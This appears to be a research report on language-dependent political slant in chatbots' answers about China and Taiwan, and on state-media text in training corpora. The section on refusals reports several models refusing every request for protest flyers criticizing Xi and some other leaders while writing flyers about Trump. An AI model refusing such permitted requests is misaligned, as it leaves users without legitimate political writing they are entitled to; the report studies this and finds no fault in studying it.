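In English, all four models were critical more often than favorable, and GPT-4o-mini was only about 4 points below DeepSeek-V3. In Chinese, three of the four were favorable on balance. GPT-4o-mini, an American model, wrote more favorably about China in Chinese than either Chinese model did in English. On Xi Jinping's approach to governing, GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral in English but most often supportive in Chinese. Its answers shifted twice as much between languages as those of Llama 3.3, the other American model, so a single figure for American models would hide a large difference.

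The results on issues concerning the United States are harder to interpret. Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favor China and disfavor the United States. The totals for the two Chinese models fit this, since their texts on American issues were more critical in Chinese. For the two American models, the balance moved slightly the other way, from +11.6 in English to +19.0 in Chinese for GPT-4o-mini and from +3.1 to +8.0 for Llama 3.3. This doesn't necessarily mean that they favored the United States more in Chinese. The issues came from Chinese news coverage of the United States, and the three on which GPT-4o-mini's answers differed most between languages were "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S.", the diplomatic role of giant pandas and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea. A text can be favorable to any of these without being favorable to the United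 States.

Lim and Röttger also compared the language gap with the origin gap. They measured both with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts contain the same shares of favorable, neutral and critical texts and rises as the shares move apart. The average over the 60 issues was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so language mattered slightly more overall. It mattered most on Chinese subjects such as Xi's governing style and the handling of COVID-19, while the origin of the model mattered more on American subjects such as economic policy and influence in Latin America.

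A different design led to a similar conclusion. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, whose authors work mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, deals with the problem that some models agree with almost anything. A model that agrees with the statement "China is more to blame than the United States" may simply be agreeable. The researchers therefore also gave it the reverse, with the countries swapped. If *a* is the model's general tendency to agree and *c* its actual leaning, then

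agreement with the statement = *a* + *c*

agreement with the reverse = *a* − *c*.

*c* is half the difference between the two, so the agreeableness cancels out. Across 19,712 responses, all 11 models, including the American ones, leaned more towards China in Mandarin. The language of the question, the origin of the model and the subject had effects of about the same size.

The two studies disagree on whether switching languages affects Chinese models more. In the Tsinghua study the effects were additive, so switching to Mandarin shifted an American model's answers about as much as a Chinese model's. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, the Chinese models shifted more. Four models are too few to settle this, and agreeing with a statement is a different task from writing a letter or a report.

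Models with similar gaps between their Chinese and English answers can still answer very differently from each other. Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese-language answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o and found R1's more favorable to China on 99% of the prompts. GPT-4o's answers shift towards Beijing's position in Chinese, but its English answers are far from R1's.

### Ten questions about Taiwan

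Taiwan governs itself, but the Chinese government claims it as part of China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in February 2026 with ten questions about Taiwan's status, asked in English and in Chinese written in the Traditional characters that Taiwan uses. The questions ranged from "Is Taiwan a country?" to "What is the capital of Taiwan?" Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias.

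His own results support a lower number. Twelve models had different scores in the two languages, and the other five passed and failed exactly the same questions in both. Fifteen is the number of models that missed a perfect score in at least one language, which includes models with identical results in both, such as Llama 3.3, which got 9 out of 10 twice and failed the same question each time.

Of the eleven American and French models, six did worse in Chinese, two did worse in English and three did equally well in both. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored 10 out of 10 in English and 8 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8 in English and 6 in Chinese. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini got every question right in both languages. The larger studies also found that Western models tend to do worse in Chinese, but here no Western model's two scores differed by more than two points, and Ko found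 none of these differences statistically significant.

The one gap that he did find significant was DeepSeek Chat's, which went the other way, with 5 correct in Chinese and 1 in English. Ko used McNemar's test, which looks only at questions that a model passed in one language and failed in the other. DeepSeek Chat had four of these, all passed in Chinese. His version of the test relies on an approximation that is poor for such small numbers, and it gives a *p*-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The exact calculation is the same as for a coin that lands on the same side four times in a row:

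2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

By that standard, none of the 17 models had a significant language gap.

Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and his benchmark measures agreement with the position that Taiwan is a sovereign state. To pass, a reply must acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name), must not evade the question, and must not contain any phrase from a list that includes "One China principle" and "province of China". As the rules are written, a reply that explained what Beijing means by the One China principle would fail even if it rejected the principle. A reply that described both governments' claims and left the question of sovereignty open would also fail.

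This may account for some of the failures of Western models in Chinese. Ko found that their failed replies used wording such as "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China" more often in Chinese than in English. A reply that attributes a view to Beijing doesn't endorse it, though it gives that view more space. Because the scoring was the same in both languages, a difference in scores still shows that the model answered differently, but it doesn't show that the English answer was right.

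Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have trained their models to spread Beijing's message to English speakers, based on DeepSeek's result and one-question differences in Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5. He calls this speculative, and the results may also be due to the script he used. Questions in Traditional characters may lead a model to draw on text from Taiwan and Hong Kong, which would raise its score in Chinese. Ko did not test Simplified characters, but he expects that even Western models might follow Beijing's line more closely in them. The benchmark may therefore understate the gap that a user in mainland China would see.

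### Chatbots that search the web

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up slant from the pages they find. In July 2026, Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots, ten of them from outside China, for NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026). They chose ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread, five about Taiwan and five about the West. They asked about each claim neutrally and again as a user who already believed it.

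The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the chatbot from the French company Mistral replied that there was no credible evidence of this. When asked in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. Stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

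The results for individual chatbots are much less certain, because each one gave only 20 answers per language to these ordinary prompts. Meta's chatbot had the largest relative gap, at 25% in Mandarin and 10% in English, but that is five answers against two. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The chatbots also differed in age, with ChatGPT running on GPT-5.5 while the versions of Grok and Gemini were much older.

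Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language, and the chatbots' citations support this explanation. However, the audit didn't test the chatbots without web search, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the web pages and how much was already in the models. The distinction matters to developers because blocking an unreliable site from search results is far easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

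### Refusals to criticize leaders

American models also refuse some requests to criticize governments, but there is little evidence on whether the language of the request matters. In xlr8harder's small test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less willing to criticize the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The larger test by Meta's Oversight Board varied the country the user wanted to criticize but not the language of the request.

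That test does show that refusals varied by model and by leader. Osmonbekov reports that the board asked for protest flyers against various leaders, five times each, from a connection in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every flyer about Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand, but produced all of those about Donald Trump and King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five about Xi, in one case on the grounds that such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five about Xi. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests for any country, so such refusals are avoidable in American models, including Google's.

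Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in the Thai and Cambodian cases nearly always mentioned criminal law or laws against insulting the monarch. This suggests that its refusals have a different cause from the slant in the other tests. A model can refuse to criticize a leader because the country punishes criticism, without being biased in the leader's favor. If a model also treated a question in Chinese as a sign that the user was in China, the same caution could make it refuse more often in Chinese than in English. The board's test can't confirm this, because it did not compare languages.

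Developers have said little about these findings. Osmonbekov writes that Meta declined to comment on them and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. More companies replied to NewsGuard about its audit. Perplexity acknowledged that its behavior "can vary across prompts and languages". Mistral said that it filters sources of disinformation out of its training data and keeps untrustworthy sites out of its searches, but its chatbot used Xinhua. Inflection defended its safeguards, and Meta said it was reviewing the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek did not reply. In the published replies, no company disputed that the answers differ between languages or explained why they do.

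### The same values in every language?

*The Argument*, an American magazine, concluded that chatbots' answers reflect largely the same values across languages. This is compatible with the finding that their slant on China varies by language, because tests of values and tests of slant measure different things.

A general test of values contains few questions about China, if any, and the language effect is small elsewhere. Suppose that 3 questions out of 100 concern China, that judges prefer the Chinese answer to those three 75% of the time, and that they have no preference on the rest. The overall result would be

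0.03 × 75% + 0.97 × 50% = 50.75%,

which nobody could distinguish from chance. A large gap on one subject disappears in a broad average.

Two answers can also share a value but disagree about the facts. GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers about rural schoolchildren differed over whether China gave those children a place in a city school, not over whether they deserved one. In *Red AI?*, twice as many disagreements came from contradictory facts as from opposite opinions. A questionnaire about equality or education would have missed all of these factual disagreements, because it measures the model's values and not its claims about what is happening in China.

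Pairwise percentages don't measure how large a difference is. In Lim and Röttger's study, which let the judge call a text neutral, 54% of GPT-4o-mini's texts on Chinese issues were neutral in English and 50% in Chinese. A user who compared a single pair of answers could easily see no difference.

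## Does state-controlled Chinese text reach the training data of Western models?

Text from China's state media reaches Western models, although nobody outside the companies that build them knows how much. Waight and colleagues searched an open training corpus for wording from state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state scripts or curates, and found it in about one in sixty Chinese documents. They also got models from OpenAI and Anthropic to complete passages of this news from memory. Researchers know much less about the text that censorship has kept out.

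### From the web to a training corpus

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each month its software takes a partly random sample of addresses from a very large list and downloads the pages. By February 2024 the archive held text from over 250 billion pages. Much of this text is menus, advertisements, spam and repetition, so developers have to filter it before training a model on it.

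Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built *CulturaX*, a corpus of web text in 167 languages. They merged two existing collections of Common Crawl text and discarded pages whose language two programs identified differently. Next they removed sites on a blacklist that covers subjects such as pornography and hacking. They also removed pages that were unusual in length, repetition or other measures, including how badly a small model trained on Wikipedia predicted the text. Finally they removed near-duplicates. About half of the 444 million Chinese documents remained. Chinese makes up 3.6% of the corpus's tokens and English 45%.

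None of these steps checks who wrote a text or whether a government ordered its publication. The Wikipedia test may favor official news, because edited prose in standard Chinese is closer to an encyclopedia than a forum post is, though the team did not examine this. Removing duplicates still leaves in pages that reprint part of a state article among other material, because the software treated two pages as duplicates only if about 80% of their five-word sequences were the same.

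State media is also easier to collect than much other journalism. Many independent publishers charge readers, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. Waight and colleagues argue that state-owned outlets have not faced the same financial pressure and often leave their articles free to read, which makes those articles more likely to be included in web crawls. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much independent news is missing from the crawls because of paywalls. In China, paywalls are only part of the explanation, because the government also restricts independent reporting.

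### Finding state text by its wording

To search for state-coordinated media, the researchers compared about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with two sets of examples. The first set was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to government scripts. The second was 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". Alibaba developed the app, reportedly together with the Publicity Department.

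They looked for shared sequences of five words. Take the sentences "The meeting was held in Beijing on Monday" and "The meeting was held in Shanghai on Monday". Each has eight words and therefore four five-word sequences, but only "the meeting was held in" appears in both, because the other three include the name of the city. If no sequence repeats within a document, the cosine similarity of two documents is

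shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B),

which here gives 1 / √(4 × 4) = 0.25.

A pair counted as a match if its similarity was at least 0.2. Two whole pages rarely reach that by accident, although two short sentences can. If an article has 400 sequences and a web page has 900, they must share at least 0.2 × √(400 × 900) = 120 sequences to match, or 30% of the article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among the pairs just above the threshold, one assistant saw signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, so most of the matches are probably real.

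The search matched over 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents. Among those that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

These figures count every page that contains some state wording, but most of those pages are not reprints of a state article. Many are a jumble of unrelated items. If the matched pages are of average length, they make up only about 0.06% of all tokens in the corpus (1.64% of 3.6%). But a model that answers a question in Chinese about the Communist Party draws mainly on Chinese text about the Party, where the share is far higher.

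The team also tried a broader definition of state media that included 7.2 million web articles from the state news agency Xinhua and almost 90,000 transcripts of state television's evening news. Match rates were higher on every subject, including soccer and the weather, as expected, because these outlets also cover ordinary news.

### Where the matching pages come from

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The true share may be somewhat higher because the list of sites was incomplete, but most of the matches still seem to come from elsewhere. The ten domains with the most matches include Xinhua and the central government's website, but also the websites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Together they have about 21,000 matched documents, less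 than 1% of the total.

State wording gets into the corpus in at least two ways. Common Crawl collects newspapers that must print government scripts, and pages by other people who copied the text or use the same official phrases. Waight and colleagues think the second is probably more common. A match doesn't prove that someone copied a particular article, because both texts may use the same stock phrase. So the 1.64% includes text by ordinary writers who have adopted official language, as well as text that the government placed directly.

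Most of the matches are on other sites, so developers can't remove much of this text by blocking state media sites. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters sources of disinformation out of its training data. Such a filter would remove Xinhua's own pages but miss the same sentences on a machinery company's site.

### The comparison with Chinese Wikipedia

Waight and colleagues write that this 1.64% is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison should be treated with caution because they counted the two sets of documents differently.

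| What they counted in CulturaX | Method | Share of Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with state-coordinated wording | Text | 1.64% |
| Pages on Chinese government and court sites | Web address | 1.65% |
| Pages on Wikipedia | Web address | 0.04% |
| Pages with wording from Chinese Wikipedia | Text | 0.13% |

Counted by web address, government and court sites do have 41 times as many pages as Wikipedia. Using the text matches instead of the government sites gives the same ratio because the first two rows happen to be almost equal. But the text matches include every copy of a sentence anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia count includes only Wikipedia's own pages. Removing duplicates can also delete a Wikipedia page and keep a copy of it on another site.

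The fairer comparison searches for text from both sources. Waight and colleagues used the same threshold to search for text from 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles, a collection similar in size to the state one. State-coordinated wording was about 12 times as common as wording from Wikipedia. That is still a large difference, but the summary on their companion website includes only the figure of 41.

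Neither ratio necessarily holds for commercial models. Some developers add curated collections such as encyclopedias and books to their web text, which would raise Wikipedia's share.

### What commercial models can recite

CulturaX is public, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret. Their data probably overlaps somewhat with CulturaX, since web crawls supplied a substantial part of the training text for models such as GPT-3 and Llama, as Nguyen and colleagues note. But each company selects and filters text in its own way, and the amount of Chinese varies. Waight and colleagues believe Meta's Llama 2 was trained on almost no state-coordinated media, because its training data contained so little Chinese.

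They therefore tested the commercial models directly. A model that has seen a passage many times in training can sometimes continue it almost word for word, which researchers call memorization. The team selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and, for comparison, the 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese documents in CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one.

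The measure was edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a normalized distance from 0, for an exact copy, to 1. Turning "serve the people" into "serve all people" takes three replacements in 16 characters, so the normalized distance is 3/16, or about 0.19. A phrase counted as memorized if its normalized distance was below 0.4, which allows small differences in wording. Research assistants checked a sample of completions and found that the measure became much less reliable above that point.

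The five models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the comparison phrases. The team left out phrases that a model refused to complete. With a stricter limit of 0.2, about half of the memorized state phrases still counted as memorized. Some completions were exact, including one that began with "Xi Jinping's Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" and continued through a list of numbered party slogans.

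One might object that official phrases are simply easy to guess. The researchers tested this by looking at how the first half of each phrase continued in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents. They measured the variety of continuations with Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of cases with a particular continuation. If a phrase always continues in the same way, *H* is 0. That was true of 44% of the comparison phrases but only 6.5% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were generally harder to guess.

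The comparison phrases were also far more common than the state phrases. The opening of the typical comparison phrase appeared 3,469 times in the sample, against 89 times for the typical state phrase. Many comparison phrases were standard notices, such as a disclaimer that a website doesn't endorse the articles it hosts. Repetition normally increases memorization, so the models should have memorized the disclaimers much better, but they did not. The companies' training data may have more state text than CulturaX, or the companies may be better at removing disclaimers, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

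The team also tested the models on longer passages. They chose 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. Together, the models completed 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus completed the most, 26, or 0.4% of those it received.

Waight and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had trained on complete state articles. Some passages support this better than others. Three models continued a report on China's May 2015 interest rate cut with the correct new rates for loans and deposits, which they could hardly have guessed. Four continued Xi's condolence message to Vladimir Putin after an aircraft fire in Moscow. But Xi's message to Lebanon after the Beirut explosion, also among the 37, ends almost identically, so a model could have completed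 either from the general pattern.

### What memorization can show about a secret corpus

If a model completes many distinctive phrases that are hard to guess, it was almost certainly trained on them. But the percentage it completes doesn't measure how much of its training data was state text. A rate of 10% does not mean that a tenth of the Chinese training data came from the state. Models can recite only a small part of their training data, about 1% according to an estimate the researchers cite for one model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers therefore chose the phrases that a model was most likely to have memorized. For the same reason, a model that can't complete a phrase may still have been trained on it.

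Memorization also doesn't show which source the text came from. A party slogan could come from the *People's Daily*, a school essay or a foreign article criticizing the slogan. And a model that can recite a slogan won't necessarily express the same view when asked for an opinion, so the text's effect on answers needs a separate test.

In 2026 the team gave the same 2,000 phrases to models newer than those five. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the companion site's section on this test, newer and larger models memorize more, and they still complete state phrases more often than general web text. So the companies have not removed enough of this material from their training data to stop models reciting it. The increase doesn't show that the companies now use more of it, because larger models memorize more of whatever they train on.

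### The text that is missing

Censorship can slant a corpus just by removing text. If the authorities delete critical accounts of a protest, most of the remaining text may be official statements, and a model trained on it will learn those as the normal way to describe the event.

Researchers can search a corpus for scripted sentences, but not for text that is missing because of censorship. To find out how much is missing, they need to know what people would have written without censorship. If a search for a subject finds nothing, the reason could be censorship or a lack of interest in the subject.

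Missing text also affects the measurements of added text. Suppose that people would freely write 900 pages about a party meeting, and the state adds 100 scripted ones. The scripted share is 10%. If censorship removes 500 of the other pages, the share rises to

100 / (100 + 400) = 20%,

although the state has not published anything more. Some of the high match rates for political keywords in CulturaX could have come about in this way. The rates can't show how much is due to the state's own output and how much to the removal of everything else.

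One way around the problem is to compare a censored text with a similar uncensored one. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who both later worked on the *Nature* study, compared Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia run by the Chinese search company Baidu, with Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in mainland China. They trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. This older technique represents every word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Researchers can therefore measure how closely a word such as "democracy" is associated with positive or negative adjectives.

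Embeddings trained on the two encyclopedias had different associations for democracy, freedom, collective action and a range of people and events in Chinese history. These differences carried over into programs that used the embeddings for other tasks. A developer's choice of encyclopedia could therefore change a program's political slant, even if the developer never thought about Chinese politics.

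The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. Because of the block, many of Chinese Wikipedia's editors live outside the mainland, and they may see politics differently for reasons other than censorship. Baidu Baike may also contain official wording that its contributors added. The result therefore probably reflects the combined effect of deletion, self-censorship, official language and different authors. The comparison also used small models trained on a single source, while a modern language model trains on both kinds of text together with a lot of English.

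Yang and Roberts returned to the subject in an essay, "The Authoritarian Data Problem" (2023). Waight and colleagues cite it in arguing that authoritarian governments are especially well placed to shape the open web text that models learn from, since these governments can spread their own message and crowd out others. *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, a short account of the *Nature* findings in Good Authority, calls for more transparency about training data. If companies agreed, researchers could search the data for state text instead of inferring its presence from what models recite, though they would still have to estimate what censorship had kept out.

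## Does training on that text change a model's answers, and why more in Chinese?

Even a modest amount of state-scripted news in the training text makes a small model's answers about China more favorable to the Chinese government, and the change is largest when the questions are in Chinese. Waight and colleagues showed this by changing the training text of an open-weight model, which outsiders cannot do with GPT or Claude. It is harder to tell how much of the language gap in commercial models comes from such text, because those models train on a different mix of text and get much more post-training.

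### Four versions of one model

The ideal experiment would train a large commercial model from scratch twice, once with state text and once without. That would cost too much, and the companies don't publish their training procedures. The researchers instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model from 2023. Only 0.13% of Llama 2's original training text was Chinese, or about 2.6 billion of two trillion tokens, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024).

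The team trained one version of Llama 2 on news articles that the state had scripted. They trained a second on unscripted articles from newspapers that the state also controls, matching each to a scripted article from the same year, on a similar topic and of similar length. They trained a third on general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, after removing any page that overlapped noticeably with state-coordinated media. The baseline was the original Llama 2, with no extra Chinese text.

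The training software processed 64 examples at a time and adjusted the model after each batch. It saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 100 batches and stopped after 1,000:

64 × 100 = 6,400 examples per checkpoint

64 × 1,000 = 64,000 examples in all.

The paper sometimes calls these examples documents, but each corpus held only 41,517 articles, so some articles must have appeared more than once or in several pieces. Each example could hold up to 512 tokens, so by the first checkpoint the model had trained on at most 3.3 million extra tokens, equal to about 0.13% of the Chinese text already in Llama 2's training data.

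The team gave every checkpoint and the baseline the same post-training so that they could answer questions. This used 6,706 sample instructions and replies, nearly all in English. The team then asked each version the 828 political questions from its audits of commercial models, 144 of them about China. GPT-4o compared each checkpoint's answer with the baseline's and picked the more favorable one.

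### How the answers changed

After 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer almost 80% of the time on questions about China in Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 144) = 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the questions differ only in the name of a leader or institution, but it would have to be several times larger for chance to explain the result.

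All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, and scripted news had the strongest effect. The table below summarizes the paper's sample replies after 64,000 training examples.

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| General web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, voting is free and the system is multi-party |
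| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but many rules are unfair and candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers to the first question become more favorable from top to bottom. The pattern is less consistent for the second question, where the model trained on general web pages praised the elections more than the one trained on unscripted news did. The web-page model also described the system as multi-party, although the Communist Party allows no opposition parties. Single replies like these illustrate the change, but the evidence for it comes from the averages.

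The general web pages had an effect even though the team had removed those that resembled state text. This may be because the filter looked for shared wording, so it could not remove pages whose authors had avoided criticism or expressed official views in their own words. Chinese text may also be more favorable to China for reasons unrelated to the state. Either way, comparing the scripted-news model only with the baseline would overstate the effect of the scripts.

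The unscripted articles provide a stricter comparison because they cover similar topics in similar newspapers. Scripted news still had the larger effect. But the topics were broad categories, such as business and finance or local politics, so the scripted articles may have dealt more often with the leaders and institutions in the questions. The state also controls both sets of newspapers, so the comparison measures what scripting adds to ordinary press control and leaves out much of the state's influence.

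Two further results make a flaw in the scoring less likely. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training did not simply make the model more positive about every government. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own rather than against the baseline's, scripted news again raised the ratings more than the other two corpora did.

### Shared characters and the spread to other languages

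The scripted news was in Simplified Chinese, but training on it also changed the model's answers in other languages. Waight and colleagues asked the scripted-news model the questions about China in eight languages. The effect was strongest in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese and Japanese. It was weaker in Korean, and the English answers also became somewhat more favorable.

This order matches the number of tokens each language shares with Simplified Chinese. Training on a sentence adjusts the numbers that represent its tokens, and the model uses the same numbers for those tokens in every language. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, and some, such as 国 ("country"), are the same in Simplified Chinese. Modern Korean mostly uses its own alphabet. Vietnamese has many words of Chinese origin but spells them in Latin letters, and answers in Vietnamese changed less than answers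 in Japanese. So a shared writing system seems to matter more here than shared word origins.

Earlier work had found a similar pattern for facts. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, asked models the same factual questions in up to 53 languages and measured how far the answers agreed, whether or not they were right. For each pair of languages, the researchers also calculated

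overlap = tokens used in both languages / tokens used in either.

Across the 53 languages, agreement correlated with token overlap at 0.61 to 0.74, depending on the model and the text used to measure overlap. It correlated less with how closely the languages are related, at only 0.28 to 0.40. When asked where David Cameron worked, one model correctly answered "London" in Russian but answered "Moscow" in Ukrainian. Russian and Ukrainian share many tokens overall, but the two versions of this question shared few.

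Qi and colleagues also altered a model directly, so this part of their study is closer to the state-media experiment. They edited the parameters of BLOOM-3b, an open-weight model, so that it would answer in English that Steve Jobs had worked for Microsoft. They compared its scores for Microsoft and Apple in other languages, scaled so that the two add up to 1. Microsoft's score rose from 0.05 to 0.81 in English and reached 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, but it rose only to 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek. The false fact had spread to the languages in which the model's answers already agreed with its English ones. They tested only six facts, but all six followed this pattern.

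Later research suggests that shared tokens are only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues had guessed that models with larger vocabularies would be less consistent across languages, because the languages would share fewer tokens. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) compared two similar models, one with about 250,000 tokens and one with about 900,000, and found the larger vocabulary slightly more consistent. A shared script helped in the early stages of processing, but the benefit did not last into the later ones.

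*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes a less direct role for shared tokens, in which the more tokens two languages share, the harder it is for a model to distinguish them, and so the less it separates their facts. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers increased the shared vocabulary before training, and more knowledge passed between the languages. On this account, a model can easily distinguish Chinese from English because their scripts are so different.

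### Separate languages, with English in the middle

Some parameters also matter mainly for one language. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) identified groups of these parameters and removed them. The model became much worse in that language and in closely related languages with similar letters or sentence structure, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. This suggests that a model uses some parameters mainly for one language and stores much of its knowledge in others. If so, training on Chinese news would change some parameters that affect mainly Chinese and others that affect every language.

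The shared part may lie closer to English than to Chinese. A model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a word. Wendler and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to convert the output of earlier layers into words too. They tested the Llama 2 family, including the 13-billion-parameter size used in the state-media experiment.

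In one task, the model had to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese as 花. In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor the English word "flower" had a noticeable probability. Around the middle layers, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. 花 overtook it later and became dominant only in the last few layers.

Wendler and colleagues favor the interpretation that the model's middle layers represent concepts in a form that isn't quite any language but is nearer to English. They prefer this to the idea that the model translates Chinese into English, processes it and translates the result back. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarizes later studies that also found English-leaning internal representations.

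Such shared middle layers could explain why Chinese news affected the English answers at all. But they can't be the whole mechanism, because if the same English-like concepts determined every answer, the Chinese and English replies would differ only in wording. The tests also used simple words, mostly nouns like "flower", whose meanings vary little between languages. "Democracy" appears alongside very different words in the *People's Daily* and in an American newspaper, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model gives it the same meaning in both languages.

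More recent tests have found that models carry over only some of what they learn in one language into another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes continued pretraining with no Persian text about the people and things the model was later asked about, so it could learn about them only from English. When asked in Persian, the model had a transfer score of 39.9%, which means it could access some of the English facts in Persian, but not most of them.

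Even when a model gives the same answer in two languages, it may not have transferred the knowledge from one to the other. *Skill Issue* (2026) notes that models often store the same fact twice, once for each language. A model could likewise learn one account of China's legislature from Chinese text and another from English text, and the language of the question would affect which one it used.

A larger model doesn't necessarily give more similar answers in Chinese and English. When Qi and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the BLOOM series, a fivefold increase in parameters improved accuracy but raised agreement between languages by only about 2 percentage points. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than today's commercial models. Still, the result fits the audits of commercial models in 2024, in which the larger models had wider gaps between languages.

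Most of this research tested facts with one correct answer, and a favorable tone may spread differently. The state-media experiment gives more direct evidence on tone, but the sample instructions in its post-training were nearly all in English, which may have moved the English answers back towards the baseline more than the Chinese ones. This effect can't explain the whole pattern, because the model also received almost no instruction training in Japanese or Vietnamese, and its answers in those two languages still differed.

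### How far the result applies to commercial models

The model was trained on the state text last. Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and models tend to memorize text from late in training better. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their experiment unlike commercial training, where state articles are scattered among trillions of other tokens. The order probably inflated all three effects. It doesn't explain why scripted news had the largest effect, because the other two corpora also came last.

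Every extra example in the scripted-news version came from a state-scripted article, whereas only about one in sixty Chinese documents in CulturaX contains state-coordinated wording. The experiment shows the effect of adding a small amount of purely state-scripted text at the end of training. It did not test the same articles mixed with a much larger amount of other Chinese text, which would be closer to what a commercial developer collects. A commercial model may, though, be trained on far more state text in total, and on the same phrases many times.

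To save computing power, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of numbers, the new table is

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. A square table in Llama 2 13B with 5,120 rows and columns has about 26 million numbers. At the main setting, a rank of 32, *B* and *A* together have 2 × 5,120 × 32, or about 328,000, which is 1.25% as many. The results barely changed when the team reduced the rank to 8 and so cut the size of the correction to a quarter. They therefore don't depend on that particular setting, but full training of every parameter could still have a larger or smaller effect.

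Llama 2 is also small and old. The team repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and again found that scripted news made answers about China more favorable and that the effect spread to other languages, so the result isn't peculiar to Llama 2. But Llama 3.1 8B has even fewer parameters, so the repeat doesn't show what happens in a much larger model. In 2026 the team reran some of its other studies on the latest commercial models, but not this one, which requires access to a model's parameters.

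Post-training may be the most important difference between this model and commercial ones. The 6,706 sample instructions taught the model to answer questions, but they were not meant to make its political answers balanced. Commercial developers use far more examples, along with ratings and rewards, and some of that work deals directly with politics. Waight and colleagues found that even light post-training matters. When they translated the same instructions into Chinese to teach the model to answer in Chinese, the extra news had a weaker effect on its Chinese answers.

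Given that result, heavy post-training in Chinese could remove much of the slant that a commercial model picked up from its training text. But if a company does most of its post-training in English, the model's Chinese answers may stay closer to what it learned from the web. The audits show that post-training has not removed the gap in American models. Researchers don't know how much of that post-training was in Chinese, so they can't tell whether a serious attempt to remove the slant failed or whether nobody made one.

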